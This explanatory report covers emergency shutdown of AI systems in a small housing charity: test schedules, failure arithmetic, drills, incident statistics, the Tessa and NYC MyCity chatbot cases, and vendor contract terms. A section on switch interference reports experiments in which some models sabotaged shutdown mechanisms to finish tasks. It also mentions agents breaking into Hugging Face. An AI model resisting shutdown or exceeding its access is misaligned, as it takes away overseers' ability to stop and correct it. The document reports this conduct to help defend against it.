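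| Time between tests | Approximate average | Exact average | Probability just before the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| One year | 10% | 9.4% | 18% |
| Five years | 50% | 37% | 63% |

The approximation is good for monthly and yearly tests but fails for the five-year interval, because it adds 20 percentage points every year even though a broken switch can't break again. If 100 charities start with working switches, about 18 switches break in the first year. That leaves 82, of which about 15 break in the second year. About 12, 10 and 8 more break over the next three years. The total after five years is about 63, while the approximation gives 100.

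With monthly tests, about 59 would pass, on average, before one failed, so the charity might see only passes for nearly five years and conclude that testing is a waste of time. Lundteigen and Rausand also show how to calculate how long a switch had been broken when a test finds the fault. For the charity's yearly test, the average is about six months.

### Where the simple formula goes wrong

The charity doesn't know its own failure rate, and some faults don't occur at random. Suppose the emergency account's password expires 90 days after someone last changed it, and the administrator changes it only during the yearly test. The account would be unusable for 275 days a year, or 75% of the time. The charity should change the expiry rule or test at intervals shorter than 90 days. It also makes sense to run an extra test whenever the administrator leaves or the vendor redesigns the product.

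A stop also depends on several parts all working. In a plant, these are usually a sensor, the electronics that interpret its signal, and a valve. If the parts fail independently and each failure probability is small, engineers can add the probabilities to estimate the chance that the stop fails. The charity may need a current telephone number for its administrator, a working password and a valid login at the mail company. If each of these fails once in five years, yearly tests leave a 25% chance that at least one is broken when the charity needs them, and monthly tests reduce that to about 2.5%.

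A second way of stopping the agent helps, provided it is independent of the first. Suppose the administrator can disable the agent's account and the contractor can halt the program, and each route fails once in five years. If both are tested yearly, there is about a 1% chance that neither works. But if half the faults affect both routes, perhaps because both people sign in through the same service, the chance rises to about 5%. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example with three identical devices in which a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, and those failures account for about 87% of the system's failure probability.

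Many tests are also incomplete. HSE's inspectors see tests that miss some faults because the plant is running, because a full test would destroy a component or endanger workers, or because the method is poor. Suppose the charity's monthly test is to disconnect the mailbox for ten minutes, and this finds 70% of possible faults. It would miss, for instance, a sub-agent that has its own password. If nobody ever tests for the remaining 30%, the average failure probability over five years is about 14%, compared with 0.8% for a complete monthly test.

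The charity must also decide whether to keep the agent running when a test finds the switch broken. If the agent keeps running during a month-long repair by the vendor, the probability that a shutdown fails rises by about 1.7 percentage points, twice the amount added by faults that go undetected between monthly tests. Lundteigen and Rausand note that the repair period adds nothing if the operator shuts the plant down during it. The charity could likewise stop the agent from sending letters until the switch works again.

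### What a drill has to cover

A useful drill first tests whether the person on duty can find the instructions, sign in and operate the control without help from whoever wrote the procedure. Because the administrator's laptop may hold a saved password that nobody else has, the deputy should sometimes do this instead, preferably from home on a Saturday.

The drill also has to check whether the stop halts queued and scheduled jobs. Before it begins, the contractor can queue a harmless job for the agent and schedule another for ten minutes later, each sending a message to a mailbox that the charity owns. If either message arrives after the stop, something is still running. It is also useful to record the execution time, from the decision to stop to the last action, because it determines how many wrong letters go out.

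While the agent is off, caseworkers need to do its work using the exported records. A test message about a smell of gas should reach a person. Then the contractor restarts the agent and checks that its version and permissions are right, that it doesn't resend letters, and that the stop control works again. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* describes a similar order for plants: obtaining permits, warning people, taking the system out of service, testing it, recording the results, returning it to service and comparing the results with earlier ones.

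A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented emergency, is a cheaper alternative. It can reveal that two people each thought the other had the authority to order a stop, or that nobody has the mail company's number. But a participant who says "I would disable the account" may be wrong about whether the password works, and someone has to try it to find out. Emergency services also hold live exercises for this reason. CBS News' *Massachusetts first responders practice emergency scenarios on MBTA system* (2026) reported that first responders practised on a commuter rail car in Haverhill, Massachusetts, in November 2026.

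Live tests cost money and can do harm. The agent may stop halfway through updating a rent account, or fail to start again. A tenant may report a real emergency during the test. Staff may leave something disconnected afterwards, or forget to turn the stop control back on. The contractor can reduce these risks by testing at a quiet hour, staffing the fallback beforehand and trying the procedure first on a copy of the agent. The live test is still necessary because the copy has different credentials.

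How often a full test is worthwhile depends on its cost. A one-hour test costs £180, using the earlier figures of £60 an hour for manual work and £120 for a restart. Suppose the ten-minute mailbox test costs £10, the charity has one real emergency a year, and a broken switch means five more hours of wrong letters. At £400 an hour, those letters cost £2,000. Including the small chance that a tenant gives up their home, which adds the earlier £4,000 an hour, raises the loss to £22,000.

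| Plan | Probability that the switch is broken | Yearly cost of tests | Tests plus expected loss, at £2,000 per failure | Tests plus expected loss, at £22,000 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test for five years | 37% | £0 | £740 | £8,090 |
| One full test a year | 9.4% | £180 | £370 | £2,240 |
| One full test and eleven short ones a year | 3.5% | £290 | £360 | £1,060 |
| A full test every month | 0.8% | £2,160 | £2,180 | £2,340 |

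The mixed plan is the cheapest at either price, though at £2,000 it is only slightly cheaper than a single yearly test. At that price, monthly full tests cost the charity about three times as much as never testing, while at £22,000 every testing plan is far cheaper than none. Monthly full tests compare poorly here mainly because each one causes an extra hour's outage. If the charity already switches its assistant off for a day each month so that caseworkers can practise, it should use the emergency control to do so, because the full test would then cost very little extra.

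### What organisations know about their own readiness

ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in fields such as IT audit, cybersecurity and privacy, asked more than 3,400 of them how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of these, 32% believed it could do so within an hour, 7% thought it would take longer, and 56% didn't know. In the fuller results, 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI (ISACA, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). In Europe, a similar share, 59%, didn't know how long a halt would take, and 21% said half an hour or less (ISACA, 2026).

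Some respondents who didn't know may have had a colleague who did, so the poll doesn't establish that 56% of organisations are unprepared. The confident answers are also weak evidence, because they are beliefs rather than times measured in a drill. Even so, the respondents work in security, audit and related jobs, and organisations without such staff seem unlikely to be better informed.

### How often people have stopped harmful AI systems

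The largest study of actual stops is Perez's analysis of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez took the 1,480 incidents listed in May 2026, used 80 to develop a set of questions, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently answer the questions about the other 1,400. Perez settled the models' disagreements by rules fixed in advance, decided the hard cases personally, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

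In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. A later apology, repair, lawsuit or withdrawal did not count as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop.

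Institutions stopped the system in most of the 241 cases. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or hosting companies cut off 34 systems. Automatic technical cutoffs, the closest thing to a "kill switch", accounted for only 32 stops.

Perez also asked whether a stop would have been possible in the 972 other cases. In 340 of them, somebody could have used an existing stop and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the authority to require it or nobody had built the technology. Which of these was missing depended strongly on the type of harm:

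| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share in which authority was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving agents and other highly autonomous systems. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only 6 involved software agents, too few to conclude much about an agent that writes letters.

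The 80% figure isn't a failure rate for shutdown, because the database collects things that went wrong. If a caseworker stops an agent before it does harm, the case will probably never appear there. Deepfakes and other conspicuous harms are also over-represented. Under Perez's rules, harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms counted as cases of missing authority, although the technology to screen such content reliably is missing too. Giving more weight to the missing technology would move many cases into the technology column.

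The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Two language models can make the same mistake, especially when both rely on the same incomplete news report. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The finding that most recorded harms ran their course is fairly secure, because there are too few disputed cases to overturn it, but the division between missing authority and missing technology is much less certain.

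Perez's coding also includes 580 incidents in which a stop was available. People or automatic controls used it in 238 of them (41%). This figure has all the weaknesses just described, but it suggests that an available stop often goes unused.

### When the system interferes with the switch

The formula for failure on demand assumes that switches break at random. An agent that can alter its own shutdown control might disable it just before someone uses it, and a routine test could miss this. Perez reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, and some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most were more likely to do so when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt instead of the user's message, so writing "always allow shutdown" into the agent's instructions is a poor safeguard.

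These experiments were designed to provoke resistance. In a separate benchmark of ordinary, harmless situations, the rate was about 16%. Among the 1,213 recorded incidents, Perez found only two in which a system resisted, one of them a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022. However, half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, when agents were less common, and the collection ends before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The contractor can test for this risk in a drill by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to change the stop control. If the change goes through, the contractor needs to move the control somewhere the agent cannot reach.

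### When people hesitate

In a fatal escalator accident near Boston in February 2026, about a dozen people walked past the trapped man before a passer-by called the emergency number after roughly 18 minutes, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. None of them pressed the stop button, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21 a.m.

Indifference doesn't fully explain this. Two riders briefly pulled at the man before moving on, so they were willing to do something, but they didn't use the control that would have helped. Perez also cites a study of security-camera footage from several countries, which found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. People in an unfamiliar emergency may not think of a button they have seen every day and never touched.

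People elsewhere responded much faster. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) reports that a station manager shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after a rider fell. In the July accident near Boston, after the campaign about the buttons, the person in front of the trapped rider pressed one, and WHDH (2026) reported only a hand injury. These are single cases with different circumstances, but they fit the idea that people act sooner when they have already thought about the control. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the stop buttons are as they approach. The charity could have each new caseworker disconnect the mailbox once during their first week.

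People who know how to use the shutdown control may still not use it because they doubt that the situation is bad enough. Airline pilots are trained and required to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. Yet they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. Most of the other landings probably end safely, which would teach pilots that they can ignore the rule. A caseworker who has let several odd letters go out without any complaint may learn the same lesson. The aviation industry has responded with automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. The charity's equivalent might be an alert that automatically pauses the letters after two complaints with receipts, so that a person has to decide to resume them.

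Hesitation can cause more failed shutdowns than a broken switch. Suppose the caseworker would use the switch in time in 80% of real emergencies, and yearly tests keep it working 91% of the time. If her acting in time and the switch working are independent, the shutdown succeeds in about 73% of emergencies. Monthly full tests would raise that to 79%. If she instead practised until she acted in time in 95% of emergencies, with the tests still yearly, it would rise to 86%. Doing both would raise it to 94%.

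## Shutdown as the main control in organisations without technical staff

The housing charity has so far had a contractor who can restore an index, read a log and queue a test job. Many organisations have nobody with these skills. Suppose the contract ends and the charity buys a finished assistant from a vendor. The charity's administrator, who also runs the payroll, can open the product's settings page but doesn't know how the product works. The trustees decide that she will switch the assistant off if anything goes wrong. Emergency shutdown is now the charity's main control, the measure it relies on most to keep harm to an acceptable level.

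### AI use and skills in small organisations

Small organisations are adopting AI quickly, mostly by buying ready-made tools. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) cites official statistics from OECD countries showing that the share of small firms using AI rose from 7.1% in 2023 to 17.4% in 2025. It also reports a survey of about 2,000 small and medium-sized firms, which were reached through online platforms and so are probably more comfortable with technology than most. Even so, 76% of those using AI had only simple off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks. Nearly half of the firms (46%) had minimal or no security measures, and only 13% regularly reviewed which staff had access to their systems, information an administrator needs to cut off an AI tool quickly.

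In late 2025, 25% of UK charities were using AI, adopting it or considering it, according to a representative government survey, DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). Of those charities, 27% had practices for managing AI security risks. Among all charities, 19% had a formal plan for responding to security incidents, and 9% reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers.

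The Charity Digital Skills Report 2026 found much higher use, with 79% of charities routinely using AI, according to Civil Society's *Trust issues rise as charities’ AI adoption continues* (2026). Charities interested in technology were probably more likely to answer that survey, and some may have counted employees who use a chatbot on their own initiative. Even among these charities, almost half have no trustee with digital skills, according to Charity Times' *‘Squeezed organisational finances’ biggest barrier to charities’ digital progress*.

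Local councils are larger and often have IT departments, but AI is new to many of them. The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) surveyed English councils, though only a third replied. Of those, 95% were using or exploring AI, and 56% named a lack of staff capabilities as a barrier. Among those buying AI from suppliers, 58% had at least moderate difficulty knowing how to evaluate it.

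### The case for relying on the switch

The trustees' plan has a lot in its favour. The administrator can stop the assistant without diagnosing the fault, and she can teach a colleague to do it in five minutes. She couldn't roll the product back even if she knew what was wrong, because the vendor holds the earlier versions. Most other safeguards that engineers recommend need engineers to maintain them, so an organisation that has none is better off with a simple control its staff will use.

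Small organisations can also do much of their AI-assisted work without AI, with little disruption. Among the firms in the OECD survey that used off-the-shelf tools, 70% used them to create marketing content and 56% to draft documents and reports. If the charity's newsletter tool starts producing nonsense, someone can switch it off and write the newsletter themselves in two hours.

The argument is weaker for a service that answers the public directly. A US charity and a US city have each had to decide whether to stop such a service.

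### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft helped lead the NEDA-funded team that built it. Tessa was a rule-based program that could give only answers people had written in advance. The company Cass operated it free of charge.

In 2022, Cass upgraded its systems and added a generative AI question-and-answer feature. Tessa could now produce answers that nobody had written or checked. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the change was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass never told NEDA about it and NEDA would not have approved it, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). In a statement to Cheddar, NEDA said its arrangement with Cass had left "zero opportunity for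 generative programming". Both sides could be sincere if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody pointed this one out to NEDA.

NEDA did know that Tessa had given unsuitable advice. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, in which Tessa urged her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. That wording soon disappeared. Rauws said it came from a script, not the generative feature, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also described a second complaint, in early 2023, about an answer from the generative feature. He said NEDA reported it and Cass dealt with it right away, but Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant. Even if Rauws is right, a charity worker reading a bad answer might not have been able to tell whether a person or a model had written it.

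On 31 March 2023, NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the line, which had run for more than 20 years, and begin to "pivot" to AI-assisted technology, including Tessa. Thompson later said that people had conflated two separate decisions. According to VentureBeat, NEDA also said it had business reasons for the closure and had been considering it for three years.

The plan became public on 24 May. A few days later Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, and recommended eating no more than 2,000 calories a day with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Maxwell sent screenshots to NEDA, and less than 24 hours later, on 30 May, the charity announced it had taken Tessa down.

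NEDA therefore stopped the chatbot quickly and without waiting for a diagnosis, which fits the case for shutdown. But the generative feature had been running for at least five months before an outsider with personal experience of the illness prompted the shutdown. The charity couldn't take back advice that other users had already read. Restoring the rule-based version would have been an obvious remedy, but Cass operated the software. NEDA still offered a screening tool and a map of resources, but tens of thousands of people a year had been contacting the helpline it was closing.

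### MyCity

Even in New York City, the office behind the MyCity website didn't have enough staff to build it. The office hired about 50 vendors, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The site included a chatbot, launched in autumn 2023, that answered business owners' questions about city rules.

In March 2024, reporters found that the chatbot was giving advice that would lead businesses to break the law. It told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

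New York City left its chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that its answers were "wrong in some areas" but argued that it needed real-world use to improve (Associated Press, 2024). Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*). Within days the city added stronger warnings, including one against using the answers as legal or professional advice (THE CITY, 2024). That left the chatbot with little purpose, since the city had built it to help business owners check the law.

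The city improved some answers and seems to have limited the questions the chatbot would take. Then, in March 2025, it expanded the chatbot to cover city services in general. The Comptroller's auditors later asked the chatbot twice how a business should dispose of its rubbish. It replied that it had no information the first time and gave a detailed answer the second time.

In July and August 2025, people asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of ratings were negative, while the city's technology office put negative feedback at around 2.25%, apparently by dividing negative ratings by all questions. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong, because people who rate an answer may be unusually annoyed, and people who receive a plausible wrong answer may never find out.

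The city shut the chatbot down under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who faced a budget gap of $12 billion. A member of his transition team had read the reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. In January 2026 Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. By 4 February, about 22 months after the first reports, it was offline, with a notice on its page that the "beta test has ended". The city could have taken the page down at any time, so the delay wasn't due to a missing or broken off switch.

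### Seven things that have to go right

The housing charity's plan works only if someone notices the harm, traces it to the AI, decides in time to shut it down, reaches a switch that turns all of it off, carries on without it, repairs the damage and judges when to restart.

Faults can go unnoticed for days or weeks, and tenants are unlikely to complain about a wrong answer they believe. In New York, users rated only about 3% of answers. The charity can do better without an engineer. If a caseworker reads 20 answers a week and one in 20 is wrong, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one error in the first week.

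Staff can shut down an AI system without knowing why it failed, but they have to know that AI was involved. A wrong rent balance might come from a typing mistake, a bank delay or an AI function a vendor has just added to the accounts software. In the Local Government Association's survey, 61% of councils buying AI had at least moderate difficulty understanding how AI was embedded in a product. An office with the same difficulty may switch off the wrong product while the errors continue.

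New York shows that people can have good evidence and an easy way to stop a system and still not decide to stop it. Whoever chose the product may have told the trustees it was safe, so stopping it would mean admitting a mistake. Among UK charities, 31% have assigned roles for a security incident. In the rest, it may be unclear who should decide on a shutdown.

A switch on the settings page may close the chat window but leave scheduled emails running. It also doesn't affect tools that staff have adopted themselves. About half of charities (51%) have no formal AI policy, and ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says this often leads staff to use AI informally without guidance.

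The charity then has to do the work by hand, which is difficult if it has laid off the staff, as NEDA was doing, or if the remaining staff are out of practice.

To repair the harm, the charity must find the people who received wrong answers. The vendor probably holds their conversations. If it deletes them after 30 days and the fault began in the spring, by summer the charity won't be able to identify everyone it needs to contact.

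A charity without engineers can't inspect a repair, so it may have to take the vendor's word that the assistant is safe to restart. According to Rauws, Cass had already dealt with two complaints before Maxwell's. The charity can keep a list of questions the assistant once got wrong and ask them again, but it should ask each one several times. An assistant that still gets a question wrong one time in three has a 67% chance of passing a single try and a 13% chance of passing all five if asked five times.

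If each of these seven steps succeeds 90% of the time, and they are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

If each part of a shutdown plan works 90% of the time, the whole plan works only about 48% of the time. The 90% figure is an assumption, and it seems optimistic for noticing a problem.

In practice the steps aren't independent, because the same few people carry out most of them. Suppose each step succeeds 98% of the time on weekdays, when the administrator works, and 70% of the time at weekends. The average over the week is still 90%. All seven steps succeed in 87% of weekday emergencies but only 8% of weekend ones, which gives 64% overall. That is better than the 48% for independent steps, but the charity has almost no protection at weekends.

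One step can also affect another. If the charity notices a fault late, it has more damage to repair. If many tenants use the assistant, someone may notice its faults sooner, but staff may be more reluctant to turn it off. If each of seven steps succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed can be anywhere from 30%, if no two steps ever fail in the same emergency, to 90%, if all seven always fail together.

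A shutdown can do some good even if not every step succeeds, so the 48% understates the chance that it helps. If the charity stops the assistant but can't find everyone it misled, the shutdown still protects the next tenant. Shutdown is also much easier for some uses. Someone reads every newsletter draft before it goes out, so she notices errors, has nothing to repair and can write the newsletter herself. That leaves four steps at 90% each, or about a 66% chance that all of them succeed, and a failure means an awkward newsletter.

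### The rule for emergency stops on machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires most machines to have an emergency stop, but the stop must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". The regulation will replace the current directive on 20 January 2027, according to the equipment maker ABB.

A circular saw, for example, can injure someone before anyone reaches the emergency stop button, so a guard has to keep hands away from the blade. The button is for cases where the guard fails. The regulation doesn't require an emergency stop if it wouldn't lessen the risk, such as when it wouldn't stop the machine any sooner.

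The same reasoning applies to an AI system that acts quickly or does something permanent. If the charity's new assistant can send 400 letters in two minutes, the administrator will probably hear about a fault only after the last letter has gone. She needs a control that works before the letters go out, such as having to approve the batch. The reasoning applies less to the newsletter tool, which does no harm until somebody publishes the text. A switch may be enough there, though the main control is the person who reads each draft.

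AI is also harder to guard than a saw. The saw's manufacturer knows where the blade is, but nobody can list every harmful sentence a language model might write, so a filter on its words will miss some. Limiting permissions works more like a physical guard, because an assistant with no access to a mailbox can't send email from it. Tessa originally had a strong guard on its words too, since it could use only prewritten answers. Cass's upgrade removed that guard, and NEDA says it wasn't told.

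Suppose the charity has ten serious faults over the life of the product. If shutdown is the only control and has a 48% chance of complete success, about five end badly. If narrower permissions make eight harmless, shutdown has to handle only two, and about one ends badly. The charity gains more from the permissions than it could from a perfect schedule of shutdown drills, and it can set them up in an afternoon, before any fault occurs.

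Two other requirements in the regulation are useful to a buyer of AI. Releasing an emergency stop must only allow the machine to be restarted, not restart it. Similarly, the charity should check that turning the assistant back on doesn't send all the letters that were waiting when it stopped. A machine's stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. For the charity, that equipment includes the vendor's email service.

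### Stops that last too long or come too late

Without someone who can judge a repair, a temporary stop can easily become permanent. Suppose the assistant saves the charity six hours a week, worth £120, and then addresses a few tenants by the wrong name, which costs £100 to apologise for. The administrator switches it off, and nobody feels qualified to approve a restart. After a year the charity has lost £6,240 worth of time, and tenants who used to get answers in the evening have to wait until morning. Trust may already be fragile, since the share of charities reporting a lack of trust in AI tools rose from 15% to 35% in a year, according to Civil Society.

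Permanent shutdown is sometimes right, and New York probably waited too long to do it, but it should be a deliberate decision. The charity can set a date, perhaps two weeks after any stop, by which the trustees must restart the product, replace it or cancel the contract.

The opposite problem is a service that has become too useful to stop. By the earlier calculation, the charity should stop its letters if it thinks the chance of a real fault is above 22.5%, given that doing the work by hand costs £60 an hour. Suppose the charity has saved money by cutting the staff who used to do this work, and agency staff cost £250 an hour. Its main safety measure is now much more expensive to use, and the threshold rises to 70%, so the administrator would have to be fairly sure of a fault before stopping was worthwhile.

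A switch can also lead trustees to let the assistant send more letters unchecked, because they believe they can stop it at any time. If the switch prevents 48% of the harm but the charity doubles the number of unchecked letters, the total harm is 2 × 0.52 = 1.04 times what it was without the switch. Trustees should therefore decide what the assistant may do as if the switch didn't exist.

### Safeguards that need no engineer

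The most useful safeguard is to give the assistant less access. The charity can let it read the repairs schedule but not change it, and draft letters but not send them. It should also have its own login and no access to backups. Many charities should find this familiar, since 65% of those in the UK already restrict administrator rights.

When the assistant needs to act, a person should approve anything irreversible. The approver has to see the evidence as well as the letter. Checking 40 letters against the rent ledger takes 40 minutes at a minute each, so an approver who finishes in two minutes is probably not checking them. The charity can test whether she is by occasionally including a letter with an obvious mistake.

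Limits on spending and message volume work even when no staff are available. Hemingway tested a spending ceiling, a hard stop, a pause for human approval and a breaker for agents stuck in a loop, and recommends combining such controls. Those experiments involved writing code, so the charity would need a product with the same controls in its settings. It should ask whether reaching a limit stops the assistant or only sends someone an email. A prepaid balance of £50 is a simple spending limit, provided the product doesn't top it up automatically. A cap of 50 messages a day would limit a malfunctioning assistant to 100 messages over a weekend.

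### When a vendor runs the service

A vendor will usually do the technical work far better than a charity could. It has engineers, monitors the system for hundreds of customers and can roll it back for all of them in one step. Its support desk may hear every week about a fault that a single charity would see once in five years. Supporters of bought-in AI may therefore argue that the charity need not deal with any of this, and for the technical work that is a good argument.

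But Cass ran Tessa, and its upgrade introduced the feature that later gave the dieting advice. A vendor also can't easily tell when an answer is harmful to a particular group. As Maxwell pointed out, advice to eat 2,000 calories a day looks harmless to most people. The vendor loses money and reputation by stopping its product, and it can't answer the charity's telephones while the assistant is off. If the vendor raises the chance of success at two of the seven steps, reaching the switch and judging the restart, from 90% to 99% each, the chance that all seven succeed rises only from 48% to 58%, because the other five still depend mainly on the charity.

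A vendor-run service therefore helps most when the contract specifies the vendor's duties. The UK government's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for schools and colleges in England, is a useful model for other buyers. The standards call for suppliers to test new versions before release and to state any change in a product's intended uses when they add features. Products for learners should send high-risk alerts to a named person, whose contact details the supplier confirms before the product is switched on. They should also produce reports that non-experts can understand. If Cass and NEDA had agreed on similar terms, NEDA would have been more likely to learn about the generative feature in 2022.

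The charity could ask its own vendor for these terms:

| Duty | What the contract could say | How the charity can check |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 days' warning of a new model or function, and same-day warning of a serious fault | Ask every month which version is running |
| Monitoring | The vendor asks an agreed list of test questions every day and after every change | Add a question that the assistant is known to get wrong, and see whether anyone reports it |
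| Rollback | The vendor keeps the previous version for 90 days and restores it within a day of a request | Ask for a demonstration before signing |
| Out-of-hours stopping | Someone answers at any hour and stops the service within 30 minutes | Ring the number on a Saturday evening |
| Records | The vendor keeps conversations for six months and can list who received a given answer | Ask for the list for one day last month |

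The periods are only suggestions, and keeping tenants' conversations longer creates a privacy risk that the charity has to weigh. A small charity can't rewrite a large company's standard contract, and it has even less influence over a free service like Tessa. The charity can buy jointly with other charities, pick a vendor that already offers these terms, or leave a function switched off if the vendor won't agree to give notice of changes.

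Somebody besides the vendor should be able to stop the service at night. Among the smallest UK businesses, 44% have an outside cyber security provider. If the charity has one too, it could give the provider a login that can disable the assistant but not restart it.

### A procedure for whoever is on duty

The page of names, triggers and restart conditions described earlier tells staff who decides. The back of it can tell them what to do, in words that a new volunteer could follow:

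1. Open the settings page shown in the picture and turn the assistant off. If you can't log in, ring the vendor's emergency number and tell them to stop our account.
2. Disconnect the assistant from the mailbox.
3. Put the prepared notice on the website and start answering the telephone line printed on it.
4. Send the assistant a question from your own phone. If it answers, ring the vendor again.
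5. Take pictures of the wrong answers or letters, and write down the time. Delete nothing.
6. Ring the person in charge. Don't turn the assistant back on yourself.

The administrator should put the web address of the vendor's settings page and the account number next to the first step, and replace the picture whenever the vendor moves the button. Staff should practise the procedure regularly.

### When not to deploy

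Some uses remain unsuitable even with these safeguards. An organisation without technical staff should not deploy an AI system if a single unnoticed fault could do serious, permanent harm and no person checks the system's work before it takes effect. Examples include a chatbot that replaces the only staffed line for people in crisis and an agent that sends eviction notices by itself. The organisation should also not deploy a system if it couldn't do the work for a week without it, or if the vendor can change what the system does without telling anyone.

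For less serious harm, the trustees can compare costs. Suppose the assistant would save £4,000 a year, a serious fault would occur once in five years, and each fault the charity failed to stop properly would cost £50,000. If a shutdown has a 48% chance of complete success, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.52 × 50,000 = £5,200 a year. This is more than the assistant saves, so the charity is better off without it. If the assistant can only draft letters and a caseworker sends them, the same fault might cost £2,000. The expected loss falls to £208 a year, and the assistant is worth having even if checking the letters uses up half the savings.
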